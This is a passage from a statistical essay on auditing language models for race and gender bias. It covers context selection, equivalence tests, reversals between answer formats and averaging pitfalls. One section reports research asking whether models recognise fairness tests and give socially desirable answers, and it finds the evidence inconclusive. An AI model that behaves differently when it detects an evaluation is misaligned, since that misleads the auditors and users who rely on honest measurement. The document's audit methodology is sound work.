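A model's preference for "he" over "she" can shrink without changing sign, for instance if both become less likely and "they" becomes more likely. The main experiment doesn't report the signed difference between "he" and "she". There is better evidence of a reversal from two earlier benchmarks, where bias scores shifted and sometimes reversed when Gao and Kreiss changed the prompts to emphasise gender. But asking for a gendered pronoun is a different question from asking for any word, so part of the change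 is what Slough and Tyson would call an artifactual discrepancy.

Text about gender bias probably uses pronouns differently from ordinary text, and a model that has learned both patterns would shift between them even without detecting that it was being tested. Gao and Kreiss don't claim that the models detected the test.

Rewording an instruction without changing the question may matter much less. Vohra and Ravikiran wrote two paraphrases of their instruction to rate job applications from 1 to 5. Under the original wording, applications with Black-coded names scored slightly higher than those with White-coded names. Under one paraphrase, they appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but that gap came from pairing weaker applications with Black-coded names.

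When both groups had the same applications, the two paraphrases had effects of −0.01 (−0.07 to +0.06) and −0.02 (−0.08 to +0.04). Vohra and Ravikiran then repeated the experiment, showing every application equally often under each group's names, and again found no effect of wording. A larger sample with the uneven schedule would only have made the apparent reversal look more certain.

### Hired more often but offered less

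Auditors can also ask a model different questions about the same candidate. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave 120 real résumés to seven models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They varied the name or the pronouns after it and asked three questions in separate sessions: how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and how much to pay them.

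Overall, the models were 14.5% more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified. But five of the seven, all except GPT-4 and Gemini, recommended lower pay for women. The pay gap averaged under 3 cents per dollar across industries. The largest gap, 11 cents, came from one model in one industry, under a prompt that asked for fair treatment.

The evidence for individual models is uneven. Only 5 of the 13 hiring comparisons under the basic prompt were significant at the 5% level. For pay, Gerszberg and colleagues used a test that detects any difference between two distributions, including in spread, so a significant result doesn't establish which group the model favours. However, *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) describes an earlier audit with the same pattern, in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred female names when choosing between candidates but gave women lower salaries when assessing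 them one at a time.

Some older models therefore probably favoured women in hiring and men in pay. These are two tendencies with different outcomes, so one can't be used to check the sign of the other. A company that let a model make both decisions would have to measure both tendencies.

### Rating and ranking appeals for money

Lukk changed the answer format but kept the purpose of the decision the same. Fourteen models judged 600 short appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, each signed with a name that suggested the claimant's race and gender. Depending on the format, the model rated the priority of a single appeal from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals, or divided $10,000 among several appeals.

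The gaps below are relative to White claimants. A positive gap means a higher rating or a better place in the ranking.

| Group | Gap in ratings (points) | Gap in rankings (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (+0.05 to +0.14) | no clear gap |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (+0.02 to +0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to +0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (+0.005 to +0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

Asian claimants are the only group whose two estimates have opposite signs and intervals that both exclude zero. The Gail–Simon test for two contexts, which needs only the weaker of the two estimates, gives p-values of about 0.01 for Asian claimants and 0.03 for Hispanic claimants. Multiplying by three to correct for testing three groups raises these to about 0.04 and 0.09, so only the reversal for Asian claimants passes at the 0.05 level, and it does so narrowly.

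Lukk's regression, like the analysis of Japanese résumés, assumes the gap is the same in every model, so its intervals are probably too narrow for models in general. Its estimate is also an average across models, which doesn't show that any one model reversed.

Groups that do well in ratings don't always do worse in rankings. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* reports that models chose female-named résumés more often when comparing pairs but treated men and women almost equally when assessing résumés one at a time. A simple rule such as "comparison brings out prejudice against minorities" doesn't fit both results.

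### An attempt to repeat the reversal

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's result extends to hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models and used three formats: a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, and a ranking of four applications. They planned four comparisons for each format in each domain (three racial groups against White applicants, and women against men), for a total of 36. None remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

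This doesn't mean that all 36 effects are zero. In lending, applications with Black-coded names scored 0.045 points higher than those with White-coded names (interval 0.016 to 0.074). The p-value is about 0.003, but a single small p-value among 36 must be below about 0.0014 to pass the correction. Lukk had already published the direction of this effect, so a separate test of that prediction in the three domains would need a correction for only three tests, which the lending result would pass. The gap in hiring was similar, at +0.047 points, and the gap in triage was close to zero. The rating advantage therefore seems to keep its sign in at least one new domain, at about half its original size.

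The reversal depends on the rankings. In the first sample, applicants with Black-coded names ranked 0.03 positions higher in hiring, but the interval, from −0.15 to +0.20, is too wide to rule out a penalty as large as the one Lukk found for Asian claimants.

### What the equivalence tests rule out

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore collected another 12,000 placements in hiring rankings and ran an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The test combines two one-sided tests, one against the upper margin and one against the lower, and both must be significant. At the 5% level, this means the 90% confidence interval must lie within the margins.

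| Black vs White applicants in hiring | Estimate | 90% interval | Margin | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings (points) | +0.047 | +0.009 to +0.084 | ±0.090 | 0.029 |
| Rankings, first sample (positions) | +0.03 | −0.12 to +0.17 | ±0.067 | 0.325 |
| Rankings, all data (positions) | +0.008 | −0.036 to +0.052 | ±0.067 | 0.013 |

The rating gap passes the test even though its interval excludes zero, because the effect is probably positive but smaller than 0.09 points. The test's margins are the gaps Lukk published, so passing shows that an effect is smaller than Lukk's but not that it is harmless.

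Vohra and Ravikiran's full data limit any ranking penalty for Black-coded names in hiring to 0.036 positions, since the interval runs from −0.036 to 0.052 and negative values are penalties. They give the limit as 0.052, but that is the upper end of the interval, where Black-coded names have an advantage. They disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first estimate.

The larger problem is that the test compares Black and White applicants, while its margin of 0.067 is the ranking penalty for Asian claimants. Lukk had found no clear ranking gap between Black and White claimants, so ruling out a penalty for Black applicants doesn't contradict Lukk's reversal for Asian claimants. For Asian applicants in hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran estimate the difference between the rating gap and the ranking gap at −0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.29 to +0.24. Lukk's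 reversal would be roughly +0.1 in these units, well inside that interval.

The data are also inconclusive for rankings in lending and triage. The standard errors are 0.047 positions in lending and 0.083 in triage, so a 90% interval extends about 0.08 and 0.14 positions, respectively, on each side of the estimate. Both intervals are too wide to fit between −0.067 and +0.067, whatever the estimate. A ranking gap would have to be at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage for an 80% chance of detection, which is two to three and a half times the penalty in dispute.

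For the suppliers, a standard error of 1 point gives a 90% interval that extends 1.645 points on each side, so no context could pass an equivalence test with a margin of ±1 point. Even if the estimate for a context were exactly zero, the auditor would need about 6,800 choices in that context to pass the test.

The two studies also differ in their instructions. Vohra and Ravikiran let the models give applications equal ranks, while Lukk asked models to put the appeals in order. Some of Lukk's ranking gaps could therefore come from models having to order appeals they would otherwise have tied. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's own appeals through their five models, they found +0.193 points for Black claimants in ratings and −0.064 positions for Asian claimants in rankings. Both estimates have the same sign as Lukk's results, but both intervals include zero, so they only weakly support a difference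 between charitable aid and the other domains.

### The position in the list

In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, applications listed first gained 0.11 positions (0.03 to 0.18). That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The difference between the two effects is not statistically clear, so the data don't establish that position matters more than race or gender.

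This advantage can't create a gap between groups in their balanced design. In an unbalanced audit it could, but to produce a gap of 0.067 positions from an advantage of 0.11, one group would have to appear first about 60 percentage points more often than the other. Position alone is therefore unlikely to explain Lukk's result, although a small imbalance could be enough in a model with a stronger preference for the first option.

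### Do models recognise the test?

The way an audit presents its comparison can also hide a gap. When Lukk's appeals were identical except for the names, the typical model split the $10,000 equally every time. Lukk then disguised the comparison by giving the claimants different stories, with each story used equally often for each group. The typical model split the money equally in only 2% of these cases for race and 28% for gender. The average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121.

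Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the obvious version as a test and given the socially desirable answer. In support, Lukk notes that models hardly ever split the money equally between appeals that differed only in the cause of the need, such as a layoff or a drinking problem. But a model may consider the cause relevant to who should get the money, so a better comparison would change a detail that is irrelevant to that decision.

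Vohra and Ravikiran compared applications that differed only in race with applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. In both cases, their models ranked all the applications equally. An equal ranking could therefore simply mean that the model treated none of the differences as relevant.

They also showed the models the earlier requests and asked what the purpose had been. The table shows how often the models identified the requests as a test of fairness or bias.

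| Applications in the request | Multiple-choice question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Identical except for race | 100% | 89% |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names from different racial groups | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, all names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The multiple-choice question included "a test of fairness or demographic bias" among its options, and models often picked it even when there was no demographic contrast. The open question gives a lower bound on how often models suspect a test, because a model may suspect one without mentioning it. In both versions, the models named a bias test just as often for hobbies as for race. Identical applications and apparent recognition always occurred together, so the experiment can't show which caused the ties.

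The increase from $36 to $121 needs similar caution. Both figures are averages of absolute gaps, so random variation makes them positive even when no model favours either group. An equal split removes both that variation and any real gap. The figures show that obvious comparisons can hide a tendency, but they don't show that the hidden tendency is three times as large or which groups it favours.

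### Which reversals hold up?

The best-supported reversal is for Asian claimants in Lukk's appeals, although it is barely significant after correction for testing three groups and nobody has confirmed it on new data. The opposite signs for hiring and pay are plausible for several older models, but they concern two different outcomes. Tonneau and colleagues show convincingly that changing the cue can change the size of a gap, and in a few combinations the estimates differ enough to suggest a change of sign. The reversal after a paraphrase was an artifact of the schedule.

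A reversal between answer formats matters in practice if people use the model in both formats. Suppose the supplier model favoured well-known names by 2 points when it made a single recommendation, but lesser-known names by 2 points when it ranked a list, in both conversations and screenings. The company should then treat the two formats as separate contexts. If its products only use rankings, the company can't reliably predict which names the model will favour for its customers from the result for single recommendations.

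## How can the choice of test contexts make a directional tendency look like noise?

In the supplier audit, the model leans 2.5 points toward well-known names in conversations and 2.5 points away from them in screenings. The auditor can make both leans disappear by choosing which contexts to test and how to average the results, even if every number is accurate.

### A balanced test set

Suppose the auditor collects 5,000 choices in conversations and 5,000 in screenings, because equal groups seem fair. The average is 0, with a standard error of 0.5 points. The 90% interval runs from −0.8 to +0.8 points, inside the ±1 point band, so the model even passes an equivalence test.

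But if 90% of the company's real decisions come from conversations, the lean in real use is +2.0 points, as calculated earlier. With 100,000 choices split the same way, the interval would shrink to between −0.3 and +0.3, which would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

The auditor could get any average from −2.5 to +2.5 by changing the mix of contexts. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* lists the selection of test items among the choices experimenters must make, and discusses it alongside the flexible decisions that produce false positives in psychology. In an audit, the same freedom can lead the auditor to miss a real tendency.

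A balanced test set is still the right design for comparing conversations with screenings, but it is a mistake to report its unweighted average as the model's tendency.

### Too few contexts

An audit can also miss a real average because it covers too few contexts. With k contexts and n choices in each, the variance of the estimated mean is

(τ² + σ²/n) / k

where σ is the standard deviation of a single choice, about 50 points when the two suppliers are equally good. More choices per context shrink only the second term. In the supplier audit, where τ² is 5.2 and σ²/n is 1, this gives the standard error of 0.88 points found earlier.

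If the true mean is 1.25, an audit of this size has only about a 30% chance of finding it significant. The other 70% of audits would report no clear tendency. For an 80% chance, the number of contexts has to be

k = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + σ²/n) / μ²

Here 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 is the extra distance needed for 80% power.

| Choices per context | Contexts needed | Total choices |
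|---|---|---|
| 100 | 152 | 15,200 |
| 625 | 47 | 29,375 |
| 2,500 | 32 | 80,000 |
| 10,000 | 28 | 280,000 |
| Unlimited | 27 | – |

At least 27 contexts are needed, however many prompts are used. These figures are calculated as if τ were known, so an auditor should plan for a few more contexts.

Estimating the mean takes the fewest choices when they are spread across many contexts, with few in each. Testing 152 contexts with 100 choices each takes about a fifth as many choices as testing 32 contexts with 2,500 each. But 100 choices give a standard error of 5 points in each context, which is far too large to identify the contexts that reverse. An auditor who wants to know both the average and which contexts reverse needs many contexts and many choices in each.

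### Variation that a product doesn't average out

A model's answers change with the wording of the prompt, which developers often call prompt sensitivity. They usually respond by testing several prompts and averaging the results. Averaging makes sense for wording that changes from one request to the next, like the questions shoppers type, but not for the parts of a prompt that a product keeps fixed, such as the developer's standing instructions and the answer format.

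Suppose a team tests ten versions of the standing instructions for the shop tool. The model leans +3 points under five of them and −3 under the other five, so the team reports an average of zero and a prompt sensitivity of 3 points. The team then releases the tool with one of the ten versions, and the model leans 3 points in the same direction on every recommendation. Over a million decisions, that lean shifts 30,000 of them in that direction.

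The same holds if the effects of different instructions follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation (τ) of 2.3 points. The average size of the lean, regardless of direction, is then 0.8 × 2.3 ≈ 1.8 points. These leans cancel out across many companies with different instructions, but each company's product keeps its own lean.

Repeating the test distinguishes such leans from noise. If the eight supplier estimates differed only because of sampling error, a second audit of the same contexts with fresh base texts would produce an unrelated pattern. With a τ² of 5.2 and a sampling variance of 1, the two sets of estimates should instead have a correlation of about 5.2/6.2 = 0.84.

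### Sixty-four designs for five hypotheses

Psychologists have run a repeat of this kind on a large scale. *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (Landy, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes the results of the project mentioned earlier, in which fifteen teams designed their own studies of the same five questions without knowing which answer the original researchers had predicted. Together with the original materials, this produced 64 designs, up to 13 for each hypothesis.

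For four of the five hypotheses, at least one design produced a significant effect in one direction and at least one other produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. When the organisers ran all 64 designs again on a new sample of about 7,500 people, this happened for three of the five hypotheses.

The table shows the first round for the four hypotheses that the project measured in standard deviations. A positive effect agrees with the original prediction. The last column is calculated from the mean and τ, assuming the true effects are normally distributed.

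| Hypothesis | Mean effect (95% interval) | τ | Designs with an opposite true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People report having automatic prejudices | 0.07 (−0.22 to 0.37) | 0.53 | 45% |
| Extreme first offers reduce trust | 1.04 (0.61 to 1.47) | 0.78 | 9% |
| People praise those who work without needing to | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.50) | 0.30 | 14% |
| A sports league's drug ban matters more than the law | 0.07 (−0.05 to 0.20) | 0.20 | 36% |

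Averaging across designs can make large, repeatable effects look like no effect. For the first hypothesis, the mean effect over both rounds was 0.00, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.19, but individual designs had large effects that repeated. Across all 64 designs, the effects in the two rounds had a correlation of 0.92, and the sign was the same both times for 51 designs.

The original questionnaire on prejudice included statements such as "I sometimes have prejudiced feelings", and people agreed with them in both rounds. Landy and colleagues suspect that qualifiers like "sometimes" encouraged agreement. Other teams asked the question differently and didn't find agreement.

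Leaving out the 18 sets of materials that independent reviewers rated least informative hardly changed the results, so poor designs don't explain the spread. No teams were consistently better than others at finding the predicted effects.

These studies tested people, and their designs differed in what they measured as well as in wording, so the percentages don't carry over to language models. But the project shows that capable researchers studying the same question can choose materials that give opposite answers, and that averaging over their choices can hide the disagreement.

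### A sign on the wrong axis

A steady tendency also looks like noise if the auditor records it on the wrong scale. Suppose the auditor has counted choices of the better-known supplier, which was a domestic firm in all six conversations and a foreign firm in both screenings. Counting choices of the domestic supplier instead would reverse the sign in both screenings.

| | Better-known supplier | Domestic supplier |
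|---|---|---|
| Eight estimates | +4, +3, +3, +2, +2, +1, −2, −3 | +4, +3, +3, +2, +2, +1, +2, +3 |
| Mean | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Cochran's Q | 43.5 (p = 0.0000003) | 6.0 (p = 0.54) |
| Estimated τ | 2.3 | 0 |

On the second scale, the model appears to favour domestic suppliers by 2.5 points in every context. If that description is right, the reversal between conversations and screenings resulted from the auditor's choice of names.

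However, an auditor who searches for a scale after seeing the estimates can make any set of results look consistent. Suppose the model has no tendency in any of the eight contexts, and the auditor finds some feature that matches the signs of the estimates. Once the auditor flips the negative estimates to fit that feature, all eight are positive and average about 0.8 points, which is 2.3 of the usual standard errors above zero even though the estimates are only noise. The auditor therefore needs to test the new scale on fresh data, here by comparing a domestic household name with an unknown foreign firm, and a foreign household name with an unknown domestic one, in both kinds of use.

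Combining published audits carries a similar risk, because researchers differ in which direction they count as positive. Gao and colleagues use a positive number for a gap in favour of men, while Hoffstedde and colleagues use one for a gap in favour of women. Averaging such numbers without first converting them to the same sign convention can make findings that agree cancel out.

### Items that leave no room for a tendency

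If one supplier is far cheaper and better, a model will recommend it regardless of the suppliers' names. A test of such easy cases will show no tendency, although the same model might lean toward well-known names when the choice is close. An auditor has the same problem with a model that accepts nearly every applicant.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how much prompt details matter by asking models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs. They used real résumés and changed only the signals of race and gender. Every prompt included an instruction against discrimination. With little other context, four open models had racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less, which would suggest that the instruction had worked.

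They then added a company name, job locations and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction when they had to answer only "yes" or "no".

Asking the commercial models to explain briefly before answering removed the gap. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only about the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. Across all the settings, the average gaps reached 12 points.

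Part of the change may come from how many candidates the models accepted.

| Model | Accepted in the simple setting | Accepted in the realistic setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 54% |

When a model accepts 95% of candidates, one group's rate can be at most about 10 points above the other's, and a tendency of ordinary strength will produce a much smaller gap. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), give a rough way to adjust for this limit. If Mistral's 11-point gap occurred at an acceptance rate of 40%, the two groups' log-odds differed by about 0.46. At an acceptance rate of 87%, the same difference would produce a gap of about 5 points, but the gap in the simple test was 2 points. The high acceptance rate could therefore explain much of the drop from 11 points to 2, but probably not all of it.

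A model also can't show a gap if it rejects almost everyone, as Claude 4 Sonnet did when told to interview 10 of every 200 applicants. When Karvonen and Marks raised the number to 20, it accepted 39% of candidates, and the rate was 10 to 11 points higher for Black candidates and for women.

An auditor can check for this problem by running a pilot before the main test. If the pilot gives a rate above about 90% or below about 10%, the auditor should make the cases closer calls, for example by matching the suppliers' prices more carefully.

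Every gap that Karvonen and Marks detected favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men. This held for descriptions of Meta, General Motors and Palantir, even after they removed the language about diversity from Meta's text. That is good evidence that the gaps they detected share a direction. It is weaker evidence about the settings where they found no gap, since a small gap of the opposite sign would have been hard to detect there.

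Reading the models' explanations wouldn't have helped. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender was changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either.

They also averaged each result over four instructions against discrimination. For particular combinations of model, context and instruction, the gap reached 15 points. An employer would normally use one instruction, so the individual results matter more to it than the average. The "realistic" prompts still lacked detailed job descriptions, so the gaps in an actual hiring system could be larger or smaller.

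### "Not significant" read as zero

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested an instruction to ignore gender. Llama 3.3 70B's scores favored women by 0.072 standard deviations without the instruction (interval −0.010 to +0.153) and by 0.125 with it (interval +0.043 to +0.207). The first result isn't statistically significant because its interval includes zero, but that doesn't mean the model was neutral until it was told to ignore gender.

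Llama's two estimates differ by only 0.053. If we treat them as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.059 (p = 0.37), so the instruction may have had no effect on Llama. The estimates for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell slightly with the instruction, but all stayed positive.

In another case, Spiro measured the models' forecasting bias and then tested whether human forecasters had moved toward the models' predictions once ChatGPT became available. In 179 questions that were open both before and after its release, the estimated shift was 0.023 (p = 0.36), where 1 would mean that people had moved all the way to the models' forecast. Spiro writes that the signal "disappears" once the analysis allows for people moving toward the truth. But the interval, from −0.027 to +0.073, includes both zero and an effect three times the estimate, and Spiro calculates that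 the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the estimate.

By the same formula, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size would take about 1,300 questions. Spiro suggests that about 500 would be enough, but that would raise the chance only to about 46%.

An auditor who sorts the supplier contexts into "biased" and "unbiased" would put conversation 6 in the second group. If all eight contexts had a true effect of +1, each would have a 17% chance of showing a significant effect, so the auditor would typically label one or two of them biased and the rest unbiased. The auditor would then report a scattered, unpredictable problem, even though the tendency was the same in every context.

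### When chance looks like direction

The opposite mistake is to treat a few contexts as if they were all the contexts there are. Suppose the true effects average zero over all uses, with the same τ of 2.3 points. An auditor measures eight contexts drawn at random, pools the results and leaves τ out of the standard error. The calculated standard error is 0.35 points, but the standard deviation of the mean across audits is 0.88 points. About 43% of such audits will yield a significant direction, instead of the intended 5%.

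More prompts also make this worse. With 10,000 choices per context instead of 2,500, the share of false findings rises to about 67%, because the reported standard error falls while the true variation hardly changes.

The psychologist Herbert Clark criticised this practice in language research in 1973. Experimenters tested a few words and treated the results as facts about language in general, without allowing for the chance that other words would behave differently. *The generalizability crisis*, a later critique by Tal Yarkoni, argues that the problem persists across psychology. Researchers routinely allow for differences between people but seldom for differences between stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly want to generalise across them. Yarkoni warns that this can greatly raise the false positive rate. Anthropic's guidance on error bars for model evaluations similarly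 treats test questions as a sample from a larger pool, and recommends clustering questions that belong together.

Landy and colleagues' project shows the difference on real data. For the hypothesis about sports drugs, the effect was significant in a fixed-effects analysis, which leaves out the variation between designs. The random-effects analysis, which includes that variation, gave an estimate of 0.07 with an interval from −0.05 to 0.20. The estimated means were similar, so the conclusion depended on whether the twelve designs were the only ones of interest or examples of many possible designs.

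The audit of Japanese résumés passes the stricter test. Hoffstedde and colleagues report an average advantage for women of +0.219 standard deviations, with an interval from +0.183 to +0.255. That interval describes the five models they tested. If we instead treat the five models as a random sample and use only the spread of their estimates, the mean is 0.25 and the interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.42. This second interval is more than four times as wide but still entirely above zero.

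Even that calculation assumes the models are independent. Spiro found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. With that correlation, averaging three models reduces random error only as much as averaging 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2 independent ones. Finding the same direction in three such models therefore provides little more evidence than finding it in one.

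### Drawing contexts from real use

An auditor can avoid most of these problems by deciding how to choose the contexts before running any prompts.

1. List the model's current and planned uses, with each one's share of decisions.
2. Draw the contexts at random from real traffic where possible, and keep each product's standing instructions and answer format as they are.
3. Take extra contexts from rare strata, then give each stratum its real share when calculating the overall average.
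4. Vary the users' wording and the base texts within each stratum.
5. Fix the scale for the sign, the weights and the margin before looking at the results.

Random selection matters even if the auditor is honest and hasn't seen any results. Landy and colleagues asked 141 scientists to predict the outcome of each design from its materials alone. Their predictions were related to the results even among designs testing the same hypothesis. An auditor with similar experience could choose contexts that favour an expected answer without meaning to.

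Random selection from traffic alone tends to miss rare uses. If a use accounts for 2% of requests, a random sample of 20 requests has a 67% chance of leaving it out. The third step deals with this but has a modest drawback, as the table shows for 20,000 choices when screenings make up 10% of real use.

| Choices in conversations and screenings | Standard error, screenings | Standard error, overall average |
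|---|---|---|
| 18,000 and 2,000 | 1.1 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 and 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The equal split more than halves the error for screenings but makes the overall average slightly less precise. The standard errors cover only these contexts, so the auditor still has to spread the choices over many contexts within each stratum.

The margin should apply to each stratum as well as to the total. A margin of ±1 point on the overall average would allow a lean of up to 10 points in a stratum that contains 10% of the decisions, as long as the other strata had no lean.

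In work presented in 2025, researchers at OpenAI ran counterfactual swaps on real ChatGPT conversations, changing the name attached to the user and comparing the answers. The evaluation covered six models, 66 kinds of task and millions of interactions. The mix of requests came from users rather than the auditor, which avoids the main weakness of invented prompts.

To protect privacy, the researchers used a language model to analyze the conversations and saw only summary results. They checked the model's judgements against those of human raters on other data. If the model misses one kind of difference, or gets its direction wrong, the mistake affects every context, and nobody can check the original conversations to find it.

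The study's coverage was also limited, as it signalled two genders and four racial groups through names, mostly in English and with names common in the United States. The comparison of cues showed that a gap measured with names may not keep its sign when the cue is dialect or an explicit statement. Traffic from a chat product also contains few of the bulk decisions that companies make through their own software, where the supplier model has the opposite tendency.

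The shop tool has no usage logs before its release, so the auditor has to write its test contexts by hand, preferably with several people who haven't seen the earlier results. Once shop owners have used the tool for a while, the auditor can draw a new sample from their requests and measure the tendency again.
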